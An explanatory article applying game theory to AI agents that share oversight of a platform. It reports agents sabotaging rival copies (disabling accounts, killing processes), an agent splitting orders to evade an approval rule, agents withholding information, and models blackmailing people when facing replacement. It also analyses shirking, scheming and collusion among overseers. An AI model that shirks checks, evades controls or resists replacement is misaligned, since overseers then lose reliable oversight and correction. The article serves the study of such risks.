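# Cooperation among AI agents with partly divergent objectives in shared oversight

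## Shared oversight and the private cost of taking part

In shared oversight, several AI agents are jointly responsible for checking work, watching a system or responding to incidents. An agent here is a program, built around a large language model, that plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that such agents act faster and in greater numbers than human reviewers can follow. One response is to have agents check one another.

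Suppose a company's payments, logistics, support, reporting and data teams each run one agent on a shared software platform. Each agent has its own work and often has to change the platform to do it. A careless change can take down every team's service. The company makes the five agents jointly responsible for reviewing changes before they go live and for answering alarms, which reach all five at once.

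An agent is an overseer while it reads a change or answers an alarm, whatever its other tasks. Its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, is its own team. Reading a change carefully uses tokens (the units of text in which providers measure a model's use), takes time, and keeps the agent from the task its team will judge it on. These losses are the private cost of oversight. All five teams benefit when the platform stays up, whether or not their agents did any reading.

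All five teams want the platform to work, but their agents' interests also partly conflict. Game theorists call this kind of interaction a mixed-motive game. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* describes a general shift toward such games as models go from serving one user, where their interactions are mostly cooperative, to dealing with many agents that serve different users.

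### Why copies of one model can pursue different things

The five agents could well be copies of the same model, and it may seem odd to credit copies with diverging objectives. But a model's training fixes only part of what an agent pursues in a given job. The rest comes from its instructions, the measure of its success and the resources it may spend. (To say that an agent wants or prefers something is shorthand for what these things lead it to do. It implies nothing about inner experience.)

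The clearest evidence is an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which put three copies of one Claude model to work on the same server program. Each copy was told to rewrite the program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The copies soon took each other for saboteurs. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that found and killed rival processes, and disguised their own code as a rival's. The researchers ran 120 episodes per model. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, though in some of these one copy had first locked the others out. Newer models seem better at resolving such conflicts, but even copies of the same model got into them.

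Few companies would give orders as flatly contradictory as these. More often, conflicting orders come from different sources. Reid and colleagues count any unit with its own governing authority as a separate organisation, even a single team, because the interests of such units can diverge. By that definition, five teams inside one company can be five organisations.

Much of the harm comes from giving each agent its own local target. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an invented retailer with two agents, an inventory agent that has to keep products in stock and a cash agent that has to avoid tying up money in unsold goods. The inventory agent orders three months of buffer stock, and the cash agent delays the orders. The inventory agent marks everything "critical". The cash agent then demands the finance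 chief's approval for any order above $10,000, and the inventory agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts, runs out of some goods and overstocks others. The approval rule is a form of oversight, and the inventory agent defeats it while doing its ordinary job.

A limited budget can create conflict between agents even when their metrics are aligned. Reid and colleagues' 2026 report gives the example of a fixed daily pool of credits for calling an outside service. Each agent uses the service whenever that helps its own task, so the pool runs out well before the reset and every task stalls, including those of agents that used few credits. Under a cap like this, each check an overseer makes leaves it less for its own work.

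Some of the divergence may come from training. Developers train groups of agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earned a reward. If the whole group receives a single reward at the end, an agent that did nothing earns as much as one that did the work. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) warns that such rewards hide individual contributions and can encourage free-riding. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes "lazy agents", which contribute little and rely on the rest, as a persistent problem in the field. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that spreading credit evenly also gives a pivotal message the same weight as routine chatter. An overseer would then learn no more from catching a disastrous change than from making an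 idle remark.

The natural fix is to reward each agent for what it contributed. The counterfactual method estimates this by comparing the group's result with the result without that agent. It often improved the reasoning of pairs of agents on mathematics problems, though the gains varied by model and dataset. It would suit oversight poorly because most checks find nothing, and in those cases the result would have been the same without the checker, so the checker would get no reward for its effort. Individual credit may also push agents to claim or conceal contributions, as Anderson expects in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

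### What a check is worth to the agent that makes it

Defection means choosing the privately better action at the group's expense, and free-riding is the kind of defection that consists in enjoying oversight done by others without contributing. The standard model of defection is the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation tried out on a couple of colleagues in 1950. Let two of the five agents each decide whether to read the other's changes properly (cooperate) or wave them through (defect). If both cooperate, each receives the reward, R. If both defect, each receives the punishment, P. If only one defects, it receives the temptation, T, and the agent that did the reading receives the sucker's payoff, S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

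T > R > P > S.

Each agent then does better by defecting, whatever the other does. It gets T instead of R if the other cooperates, and P instead of S if the other defects. So both defect and get P, though both would prefer R. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. Nash (1950) introduced the idea in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*.

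The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the argument for defecting requires only that each agent know its own payoffs, so telling overseers more about each other does not remove the problem. It also points out that a single determined defector can be enough to make both agents defect. Suppose the reporting agent would gladly check if the payments agent did, but not alone. Once it knows that the payments agent does better by not checking in every case, it will not check either.

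With five agents, the same structure is what economists call a public goods game. Suppose each agent owes one check. An agent gives up 1 unit of payoff to make a check, which creates 3 units of benefit shared equally among all five, so each gets 0.6. Let *k* be the number of other agents that check. An agent that skips its check receives 0.6*k*, and an agent that makes it receives 0.6(*k* + 1) − 1 = 0.6*k* − 0.4. So an agent gets 0.4 more by skipping, whatever *k* is.

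If all five agents check, each gets 5 × 0.6 − 1 = 2. If one stops, it gets 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, and the other four get 1.4 each. The agent that stopped gains 0.4, while the others lose 2.4 in total. If nobody checks, everybody gets 0, and an agent that starts checking alone gets −0.4. Nobody checking is the only equilibrium.

The exact figures matter little. The dilemma requires that a check be worth making for the group (3 against 1) but not for the agent that makes it (0.6 against 1), and the second condition depends on how many agents share the benefit. With two agents, each would get 1.5, so self-interest would be enough to make them check. With three, each would break even, and with four or more, each would have an incentive to skip the check. A single principal that owned all five services would collect the whole 3 and want every check made, so the source of the agents' objectives matters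 a great deal.

The problem is different if a fault in any unread change brings down the whole platform. Then the full benefit of 15 arrives only if all five agents check, and otherwise there is no benefit. The table compares what one agent receives in the two cases.

| What happens | Each check adds 3 | Benefit only if all five check |
|---|---|---|
| All five check (R) | 2 | 2 |
| The agent skips, the other four check (T) | 2.4 | 0 |
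| Nobody checks (P) | 0 | 0 |
| The agent checks alone (S) | −0.4 | −1 |

In the right-hand column, R > T ≥ P > S. Games with this ordering are called stag hunts, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. Everyone checking is now an equilibrium, because an agent that skips the check lowers its own payoff by 2. Nobody checking is also an equilibrium, because a lone check achieves nothing. An agent's best choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks the others are to check. If it thinks each of the other four will check independently with probability *p*, checking is worthwhile only if 3*p*⁴ > 1, so *p* must be above about 0.76.

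The two games need different remedies. Overseers in a stag hunt need assurance that the others will take part, and a visible record of who has checked what might provide it. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can see from the same record that the others have done their part and that it can safely skip its own. Cooperation there requires changing the payoffs or what the agents care about.

A laboratory study of reliability, *Effect of disclosing the relation between effort and unit reliability*, shows how a system's design determines which problem its overseers face. Two workers each hold 20 tokens of play money, can spend some on maintaining a unit, and each earn 25 more if the system runs. When both units have to work, in equilibrium either both workers spend nothing or both spend six. When one working unit is enough, either both spend three, or one spends six and the other spends nothing.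 Alarms often resemble the second case, because one responder is enough and each agent would prefer that another respond. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma.

*Optimal strategies and cost-benefit analysis of the n-player weightlifting game* offers a rough test for telling the cases apart. In the two-player version, each player decides whether to help lift a weight, at a cost *c*, for a benefit *b* if the lift succeeds. If the first lifter adds less than *c*/*b* to the probability of success, nobody lifting is an equilibrium. It is the only equilibrium if the second lifter would also add less than *c*/*b*, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If the second would add more, both lifting is also an equilibrium, as in the stag hunt. For shared oversight, the relevant figure is therefore how much the last check adds once the others are in place. It may add almost nothing when five agents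 all read the same change, but it can add a great deal when each guards a different part of the platform.

All of this describes incentives, which agents may not follow. The Cooperative AI Foundation is cautious about drawing conclusions from how language models play textbook games. The games are well known enough to appear in training data, small changes in wording greatly affect the results, and a model that plays badly may "cooperate" only because it failed to identify the move that would benefit it most. Apparent defection should be interpreted with the same caution.

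### Unwilling agents and uncoordinated ones

When a bad change goes live unread, the agents may have been tempted to skip reading it. Each of the five may also have assumed another was handling it, or one may have found the fault and written a report that the others misread. An agent fails to cooperate when it could have done its share but did something else, whereas coordination fails when willing agents do not manage to fit their actions together. An outside observer would see an unread change in either case.

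Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) separate the two experimentally in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. Ten copies of a model work on tasks that each require several pieces of information held by other copies. Sending a piece costs the sender nothing and earns it nothing, and every agent is instructed to maximise the group's revenue. The researchers automate one side of the exchange at a time. When software makes all the requests, any remaining shortfall comes from agents that do not answer. When software answers all the requests, any remaining shortfall comes from agents that fail to ask for information or submit finished work.

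OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible output without help, 15% when software did the asking and 95% when software did the answering. It could do the work but withheld what the other agents needed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had trouble with asking instead. It reached 31% without help, 86% when software did the asking and 26% when software did the answering. Different remedies therefore helped the two models. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece sent nearly tripled o3's output but raised Flash's by only 10%, while a plain list of steps raised Flash's by 21%.

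The separation is less clean than the results from these two models suggest. A smaller model, o3-mini, reached 50% by itself but only 17% once software made the requests, so a flood of automatic requests may change how agents answer. The models also date from 2025. Still, some agents withheld help even though they lost nothing by giving it, which complicates the arithmetic of the public goods game. Reducing the private cost of a check to zero would not guarantee that any agent makes it.

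Better communication does not always help either. *CollabSim* (2026), a study of how language-model agents collaborate, describes two kinds of failure. In a trading game, ten agents never formed a joint plan. One gave up on trade and made all five types of shape it needed, and the group broke up into isolated producers. In an investment game, agents chose between a guaranteed private return and a group pot. They understood each other well in discussion, and assured one another that they would all take the private return. Similarly, five overseers could use a message board to draw up a rota, or to find out that none of the others are checking.

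Pairs of agents can also underperform when their interests don't conflict. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), two agents with different views of the same problem did worse than the upper bound for a single agent. They first made up facts that neither could see, then failed to ask each other for the information they lacked. A bonus for honest effort would not have helped them.

In practice the two failures overlap. Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and gave them no means to coordinate. They flooded it with automated requests, up to 30 a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Each agent put its own jobs ahead of the others', though all of them would have done better by agreeing to take turns. Similarity did not prevent defection in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, where agents could talk to each other.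 They all settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same moment.

### Four positions

Opinions differ on what the five agents will do and how to respond. Some expect agents to shirk, because each gains by leaving the checks to the rest. Others think rules can make oversight worthwhile for each agent. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring, prizes and sanctions (penalties imposed on an agent for defecting) so that doing the right thing becomes an agent's best option. A third view is that agents may keep checking without being rewarded if they plan ahead, care about what happens to others and have a sound co-player model, meaning an estimate of another agent's goals and likely actions. A fourth view is that close cooperation among overseers is itself a danger, because it can turn into collusion, which is cooperation that defeats the purpose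 their principals set them.

Part of the disagreement is factual. One question is whether agents respond to a private saving of 0.4 as the game assumes, or simply follow instructions to check. If they do respond, it matters whether anyone can detect a skipped check at a cost below the 2 that the check adds, and who will bear that cost. An agent's concern for others would have to persist when checking costs more than 0.4 and when its colleagues don't share that concern. Another question is whether the trust that gets five agents to check the platform would also lead them to cover for one another when their own teams ask what went wrong.

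## The case that agents will leave oversight to others

The pessimistic position draws on economics decades older than language models. In the public goods game, each of the five agents received only a fifth of what its check was worth, too little to make checking worthwhile. If the company can observe only the total benefit, no other way of dividing it would make checking worthwhile for all five.

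### Why no division of the benefit is enough

In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1981) studied groups whose members cannot see how hard the others work. Moral hazard means that people can save effort at someone else's expense because their actions are hidden. In such a team only the joint result is visible, so each member's pay can depend only on that result.

Five checks create 15 units of benefit, and four create 12. Skipping a check saves the payments agent 1 unit, so to deter it, its share must be at least 1 unit lower when the total is 12 than when it is 15. The same is true of the other four agents. Since nobody can tell who skipped, all five shares must fall together, by a combined total of at least 5 units. But the benefit falls by only 3, so however the company divides it, at least one agent gains by skipping.

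An equal split would be enough if each check created more than 5 units. Effort usually comes in degrees, though, and then the problem affects every team of two or more. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the proof. Agent *i* makes an effort *a*ᵢ at a private cost *v*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ). The team produces *x*, and agent *i* receives a share *s*ᵢ(*x*). The shares add up to *x*. Output minus everyone's costs is greatest when the last bit of each agent's effort adds exactly as much output as it costs:

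∂*x*/∂*a*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ′(*a*ᵢ).

An agent that maximises its own payoff, *s*ᵢ(*x*) − *v*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ), stops when the last bit of effort adds as much to its share as it costs:

*s*ᵢ′(*x*) · ∂*x*/∂*a*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ′(*a*ᵢ).

Both equations can hold only if *s*ᵢ′(*x*) = 1, so every agent must receive the full value of any extra output. But the shares add up to *x*, so the agents together receive only one unit for each extra unit they produce, and two or more agents cannot each receive that whole unit.

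Border calls this a "fake proof" because it covers only smooth sharing rules, and a rule that jumps at some level of output might do better. The complete proof uses the same accounting as the five-agent example. To deter all *n* agents from slacking slightly, total pay must fall by at least *n* times what the least tempted agent would save. Near the efficient point, that agent's slacking lowers output by only about what the agent saves.

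In the earlier arithmetic, self-interest was enough to make two agents check. The theorem implies that each would still stop reading too soon, because it gets only half the value of the last minute it spends reading. Hasty reading is therefore a problem even when agents skip no checks, and a log of who checked what would not reveal it.

### What an outside party would have to do

Holmstrom's solution is to let the agents' shares add up to less than the output. An outside party pays each agent more than its private cost if output reaches the efficient level, and nothing if it falls short. The company could offer each agent 2 units if the team produces the full 15 units of benefit. An agent that skips its check then saves 1 and loses 2, and the company keeps 5 if every agent does its check. Holmstrom considers running such schemes an essential role for the principal of a team. This role gives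 firms whose owners and workers are partly separate an advantage over partnerships that divide all their output among the partners.

This requires the people in charge to measure the total reliably, but most unread changes are harmless and leave no sign that anyone skipped them. They also have to carry out the threat. If one agent skips its check, they must refuse to reward the four that did theirs, even though 12 units of benefit are available to share.

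The company also profits from refusing to pay, because it keeps 5 when all five agents check and 12 when one does not. It would therefore gain by secretly paying one agent slightly more than 1 to skip. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984) point out in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* that the outside party has a moral hazard of its own, which can make the arrangement not credible. They give this as one reason such schemes are less common than active supervision, even though supervision costs more. A company that relies on the platform itself has less to gain from a skipped check, but an outside contractor running the scheme might be tempted.

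Even if the agents trust the company completely, they may all stay idle, because the payment has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. With a payment of 2, an agent will check only if it thinks each of the others will check with probability above about 0.84.

Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that the scheme does not generally produce efficient effort from risk-averse agents. The best alternative that keeps all the output within the team is what he calls a "massacre" contract, which punishes every agent but one when output is low. That contract would be hard to defend to four teams whose agents had done their checks.

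### When one report is enough

When an alarm reaches all five agents, they face the volunteer's dilemma, which Diekmann (1985) analysed in *Volunteer's Dilemma* as a model of diffusion of responsibility. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané staged a seizure and found that people were less likely to report it when more others seemed to be present.

Suppose every agent gains *b* if at least one of them reports, and each agent that reports loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*. If nobody reports, nobody gains anything. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, neither choice is always better. An agent does better to stay silent if someone else will report, and to report if nobody else will.

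In some equilibria exactly one agent reports. There are five of these, one for each agent, but without a rota or a chance to talk, identical agents have no way to settle on one. They do have an equilibrium in which each stays silent with the same probability *q*. For an agent to be willing to leave its choice to chance, both options must pay equally well. Reporting gives *b* − *c* for certain, and silence gives *b* unless the *n* − 1 others are all silent too:

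*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)).

So *q*^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*, which means that each agent stays silent with probability

*q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)),

and nobody reports with probability

*q*^*n* = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

The table gives both probabilities when a report costs a fifth of what it is worth to each agent.

| Number of agents | A given agent stays silent | Nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
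| 2 | 20% | 4% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% |
| 10 | 84% | 17% |
| 100 | 98% | 20% |

Adding overseers makes it more likely that an alarm goes unanswered. The chance that all the other agents stay silent must equal *c*/*b*, here 20%, whatever the size of the group. If it were lower, every agent would prefer to stay silent, and if it were higher, every agent would report. Ninety-nine colleagues are therefore no more likely than one to produce a report, but an agent with ninety-nine is much more likely to stay silent itself. Its expected payoff is *b* − *c*, the same as if it always reported, so it gains nothing from having colleagues.

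*Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* recommends increasing the damage that follows when nobody volunteers, which makes it more likely that someone will. If that damage, *b*, rises from 5 to 20 times *c*, the chance that none of the five agents reports falls from 13% to about 2%. The paper also finds that the dilemma persists even among close relatives, which are perhaps the nearest thing in nature to copies of one model.

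It can be hard to say afterwards which agent was at fault. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, hold an agent responsible for an outcome if it could have prevented that outcome whatever the others did. By this test, all five agents are responsible for an unanswered alarm, since any one of them could have answered it. But if any unread change can bring down the platform, no agent is responsible for an outage, because none could have guaranteed the platform's safety alone. Having agents act in a fixed order, each knowing what the earlier ones did, can sometimes fix the problem of no agent being responsible, but it cannot fix the problem of all of them being responsible.

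People do better than the equilibrium predicts. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But larger groups also ended up without a volunteer less often, which contradicts the theory. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (Ginzburg, 2025), this is the usual pattern in experiments.

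In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) tested much larger groups. In a game played only once, 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia could each secure 10 euros for everyone in their group by paying 5 or 8 euros. At the lower price, 31% volunteered in groups of three and 21% in a group of about 100, where the equilibrium rate is below 1%. Only 67% of the groups of three had a volunteer, but every group of 15 or more did. Volunteering did not fall steadily as groups grew, so even the first prediction held only loosely.

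Goeree and colleagues can explain their results by adding random noise to people's decisions. If such noise made each of 100 agents report 5% of the time, at least one would report in more than 99% of cases. But this calculation assumes that the noise is independent across agents, and copies of one model that see the same alarm may well all hesitate. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all defected at the same moment, which suggests that this is a real possibility. The human results may therefore be too optimistic a guide to how AI overseers would behave.

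A volunteer may also come forward too late. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment in which Babcock and colleagues gave groups of three people two minutes to find a volunteer. About 84% of the groups succeeded, but in roughly two-thirds of those the volunteer waited until the last moments. During an outage, a delay like this could allow much of the damage that a report was meant to prevent.

### Who watches the overseers

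The five agents could watch one another and penalise any that skip checks, but like checking, this work lowers the payoff of the agent that does it. Suppose catching and penalising a shirker lowers an agent's payoff by 1 unit, and the penalty brings back one check worth 3 units. The agent that did the work gets only 0.6 of those 3 units, so it does better to let another agent do it. Leaving others to sanction defectors is called second-order free-riding. The economist Fahad Khalil and co-authors describe a similar problem among several principals that monitor the same agent. When the principals cannot verify one another's monitoring, each relies on the rest, and there may be less monitoring than if they had cooperated.

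If the company appoints a separate agent to watch the others, it needs to know whether that agent does its job. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) traces the problem to the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to put wives under guard because nobody could trust the guards. The guards need a second level of guards, who need a third, until there is nobody left to appoint.

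Hurwicz also argues that a Nash equilibrium does not enforce itself. The equilibrium rules out gains only from moves that the rules allow, but in what he calls the "true game" players can also break the rules. An overseer might mark a change as read without opening it, or alter the log. An incentive scheme that looks sound may fail because its designer did not account for such moves.

Still, Hurwicz thought Juvenal too pessimistic. Some rules need no guard, such as a ban on leaving a car park by the wrong exit when a device there slashes tyres. Voters can serve as the top level of guards by removing officials who tolerate corruption. Hurwicz also points to "intervenors", people whose ethics rule out corruption and who have the power to discourage it in others. Finally, the guards can form a circle, in which guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and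 guard 1 watches guard 3. He adds that the circle works if being watched is enough to make a guard honest, but whether it is enough was much of the original question.

In *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?*, Strulovici (2020) objects that the circle ignores corruption among the guards. His argument starts from a doping test with two blood samples, each held by a different agency. Neither agency cares whether the athlete is guilty. The agency with the second sample can report whatever suits it, because there is no third sample to contradict it. The first agency knows that the second report will not depend on the truth, so it has no reason to be truthful. A thousand samples would not help, because the same reasoning works backwards from the last one. Strulovici proves that no system of rewards and penalties can get informative reports from such investigators if the number of possible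 tests has a fixed limit and each test costs something.

But rewards and penalties can work when investigators can repeat a test without limit, as when they check a mathematical proof. This limits how far the pessimistic argument applies to AI agents. A code change stays the same however many agents read it, so a later reader can expose a careless earlier one. A fault that disappears when the system restarts is harder to recheck, like a blood sample that testing uses up. Complete logs would help, provided the overseers cannot alter them.

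An agent's colleagues may be its cheapest monitors because, as Varian (1989) points out in *Monitoring Agents with Other Agents*, agents can often easily observe what a principal would have to pay to learn. His example is the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, which lent to people in groups of five. Two members borrowed first, and the others could borrow only if those two kept up their repayments. The bank recovered 98% of its loans, while conventional lenders there recovered 30% to 40%. Varian does not discuss the regress of guards, but his example suggests one way to end it, since the borrowers had a reason to watch one another when their own loans were at stake.

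Varian's models also show how such arrangements can fail. If the bank interviews one randomly chosen member and then lends to the whole group or to nobody, a bad borrower can use its loan to bribe the others to let it join. The good borrowers will refuse only if their own projects return more than twice the amount invested. In another of Varian's models, a productive agent shares its methods only if the principal makes this at least as rewarding as posing as an unproductive one. Similarly, an overseer that had found a fast way to spot faults might hide it to avoid being given more changes to read.

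### AI agents as employees with private information

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, apply this kind of economics directly to AI. They consider systems in which a supervisor agent, which they call the principal, divides a task among other agents and combines their answers. In their view, the economic theory applies when the other agents have information the supervisor lacks and goals that differ from its own.

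They give three reasons to expect the information gap. Each agent works within its own context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, and the supervisor does not automatically see its contents. Nobody can easily read an agent's intentions from its parameters, the numbers that training sets inside a model. The supervisor also sees only part of the agent's reasoning, if any. A supervisor could ask for all of this information, but then it would have little reason to delegate.

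An overseer that skims a change and reports a careful reading is a case of moral hazard. Economists call it adverse selection when an agent hides what it is like before it gets the job, as when a seller hides a used car's faults. Rauba and colleagues use this distinction to analyse scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that conflict with its principal's. They treat an agent that is already secretly working against its principal as a case of moral hazard, and one that behaves well until it has gained its principal's trust as a case of adverse selection. They argue that scheming is a rational response when monitoring is imperfect and goals conflict.

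Their example of a remedy is a bonus for a gold miner whose effort the employer cannot see. Hard work raises the chance of a big find from one-third to two-thirds. The miner shirks on a fixed wage, and the employer expects a profit of $1,000. With a $100 bonus for a big find, the miner works hard and the employer expects a profit of about $1,433. But the example has only one miner, and five miners who split whatever they found together would face the problem Holmstrom identified.

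It is less clear that language-model agents behave like the miner. Rauba and colleagues reply that developers train these agents to optimise objectives, so the assumption of self-interested rationality may suit them better than it suits people. However, a model trained on past rewards will not necessarily weigh its own gains and losses in a new situation. Much of their evidence for conflicting goals comes from simulations in which models faced replacement or had goals that clashed with their instructions, and some blackmailed people or leaked secrets. Such behaviour does not establish that an agent would skip a check to save tokens.

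### If designers choose the objectives

Human employees bring their own interests to the job, but developers have a lot of influence over what an AI agent pursues. They could give all five agents the same objective, so that none would have a private reason to shirk.

This objection undercuts a central assumption of Holmstrom's theorem, that the agents' shares must add up to the total. That holds for money, but a reward in training is only a number, and developers can give the same number to any number of agents. When a check adds 3 units of benefit, all five agents can score the full 3, so an agent that skips its check loses 3 and saves 1. Every agent receives the full value of any extra output, which the theorem showed to be impossible when shares must add up to the total.

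Shared objectives also make unanswered alarms less likely. If each of the five agents counts the benefit to all of them, it values a report at 5*b* instead of *b*, and the chance that nobody reports falls from 13% to under 2%. The remaining risk is that willing agents fail to coordinate, which a rota could prevent.

Designers can also reduce what an agent loses by doing checks. They might leave the tokens used for checks out of the agent's score, or give oversight to agents that have no other task. Varian gives a reason to prefer this approach to threats. In his model, a principal gains more from a monitor that makes the desired action a dollar cheaper than from one that makes the alternative a dollar more expensive.

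All of this requires someone who can set every agent's objective. In the example, that power is divided among five teams. The company could overrule them, but agents that belong to different companies may have no common authority above them. Changing the score also does not add resources, so under a fixed token allowance, checks still compete with an agent's own task. A dedicated overseer avoids that conflict, but then someone has to find out whether it reads carefully. The research on lazy agents also suggests that an agent may learn little from a shared reward about the value of its own contribution. Rauba and colleagues doubt that reward design is enough, because it has not prevented models from developing self-preservation goals.

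However, designers may not need to succeed with every agent. An overseer that cares whether its report is true would be one of Hurwicz's intervenors. Strulovici shows that self-interested investigators can have reason to tell the truth if they believe a later investigator, whose report could expose them, is likely to be honest. A few reliable overseers might therefore improve the conduct of the rest, provided the rest believed that a reliable one was likely to follow them.

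The experiment by Yadav and colleagues is hard for both sides to explain. OpenAI's o3 did not share information, even though the agents had a common objective and it would have lost nothing by sharing. Self-interest does not explain this behaviour, because o3 gained nothing by holding back.

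## The case that rules and payments can make oversight worthwhile

A company that cannot choose its agents' objectives can still change the conditions under which they interact. Tewolde argues for this approach in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* because a platform's operator may have little control over the objectives of the agents that use it. Even if developers instruct agents to give up some of their own payoff for others, the instruction may gradually lose its effect under strong pressure to perform. Tewolde therefore looks for rules under which an agent that cares only about its own payoff would still cooperate.

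### Threatening to stop

The simplest change is to have the same five agents play the public goods game repeatedly. In each round, an agent gets 2 if all five check, 2.4 if it alone skips and 0 if nobody checks. Suppose every agent follows a strategy called a grim trigger, in which it checks as long as everyone has checked so far and stops for good once anyone skips.

The threat works only if the future counts for enough. The discount factor, δ, is the weight an agent gives to the next round relative to the present one, and it can also stand for the probability that there will be a next round. An agent that always checks expects 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, which adds up to 2/(1 − δ). An agent that skips gets 2.4 now and nothing afterwards. Checking is at least as good when

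2/(1 − δ) ≥ 2.4, or δ ≥ 1/6.

So even a very short-sighted agent would do its share if the others always noticed a skipped check. They often won't, because most unread changes are harmless. Let *q* be the probability that they notice. Skipping once gains 0.4, and with probability *q* it forfeits 2 in every later round, which is worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today. The threat deters when

0.4 ≤ *q* · 2δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/(1 + 5*q*).

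If the others notice one skipped check in ten, δ must be at least 2/3.

An AI agent's discount factor depends largely on how its team deploys it. If the team discards an agent after one task, there is no next round unless its successor inherits its record. A known end date also undermines cooperation. If all five agents know that Friday's checks are the last, they all skip them because no later punishment is possible. Nothing they do on Thursday can then affect Friday, so they skip on Thursday too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of ways to get selfish agents to cooperate, avoids this by ending its repeated games at random, with an 80% chance of another round each time.

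Both thresholds for δ assume no false alarms, meaning that nobody mistakes a completed check for a skipped one. With false alarms, the grim trigger eventually ends cooperation even if all five agents do their work. If a false alarm occurs in 5% of rounds, cooperation lasts 20 rounds on average, and with δ = 0.9 each agent's expected total falls from 20 to just under 14. The agents do better with a milder threat, under which they stop checking for three rounds after an alarm before starting again. Each agent's expected total is then almost 18, and skipping a check still does not benefit an agent when the others notice one skipped check in ten.

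Punishing a skipped check by leaving the platform unwatched hurts the four agents that did nothing wrong and everyone who relies on the platform.

### Fines

A fine falls on the agent that skipped, and the other four can carry on checking. Suppose the company detects a skipped check with probability *q* and then charges the agent a fine *f*. Skipping gains 0.4 and costs *qf* on average, so the fine deters when

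*qf* ≥ 0.4.

This condition contains no discount factor, so the fine works even on an agent that will never play again. It also works whatever the other four agents do, so the outcome in which nobody checks is no longer an equilibrium. The economist Gary Becker analysed crime the same way in 1968, as a choice in which the offender weighs the gain against the probability and severity of punishment.

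| Skipped checks that come to light | Smallest δ for the threat to stop | Smallest fine |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.17 | 0.4 |
| Half | 0.29 | 0.8 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.67 | 4 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.95 | 40 |

A large fine lets the company monitor less. If it re-reads one change in ten, and re-reading costs as much as the original check, monitoring adds 0.1 to the cost of each check, which is small compared with the 2 units that a check adds for the group. But a fine of 4 is twice what an agent receives in a round, and a fine of 40 would take everything it receives in twenty rounds. Once a fine exceeds what the agent has to lose, raising it further has no effect, and the company has to detect more skipped checks instead.

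False alarms also weaken the deterrent effect of fines. Let *e* be the probability that the company fines an agent that did its check. Skipping the check then raises the risk of a fine only from *e* to *q*, so the condition becomes (*q* − *e*)*f* ≥ 0.4. With *q* at 10% and *e* at 5%, the fine has to double from 4 to 8, and an agent that always checks pays 0.4 a round on average, a fifth of its payoff. The company could return that money as a fixed payment without weakening the deterrent. But if *e* is as high as *q*, no fine will work, because an agent runs the same risk whether it checks or not.

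### Reputation, mediation and contracts

Agents from different companies may have nobody who can fine them. Tewolde and colleagues study four mechanisms that leave every agent free to act as it did before and use no outside money: repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts.

Reputation extends the repeated game to agents that keep changing partners. Suppose a platform draws five agents from a large pool for each job and shows them what the others did on earlier jobs. Partners will then refuse to check alongside an agent with a history of skipped checks. Buyers in online marketplaces rely on sellers' ratings in much the same way. This works only if agents keep one identity from job to job, since an agent that can return under a new name escapes its record. The records also have to be accurate, and agents have to expect further jobs.

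The contents of the record matter too. Suppose the payments agent refuses to check alongside a known shirker. If the record shows only that it skipped a check, its next partners will take it for a shirker as well. It would do better to check anyway to protect its record, but leaving the shirker unpunished in this way is a case of second-order free-riding. A fuller record would also show whom the agent was working with and how those partners had behaved before, but every agent would then have a much longer history to interpret.

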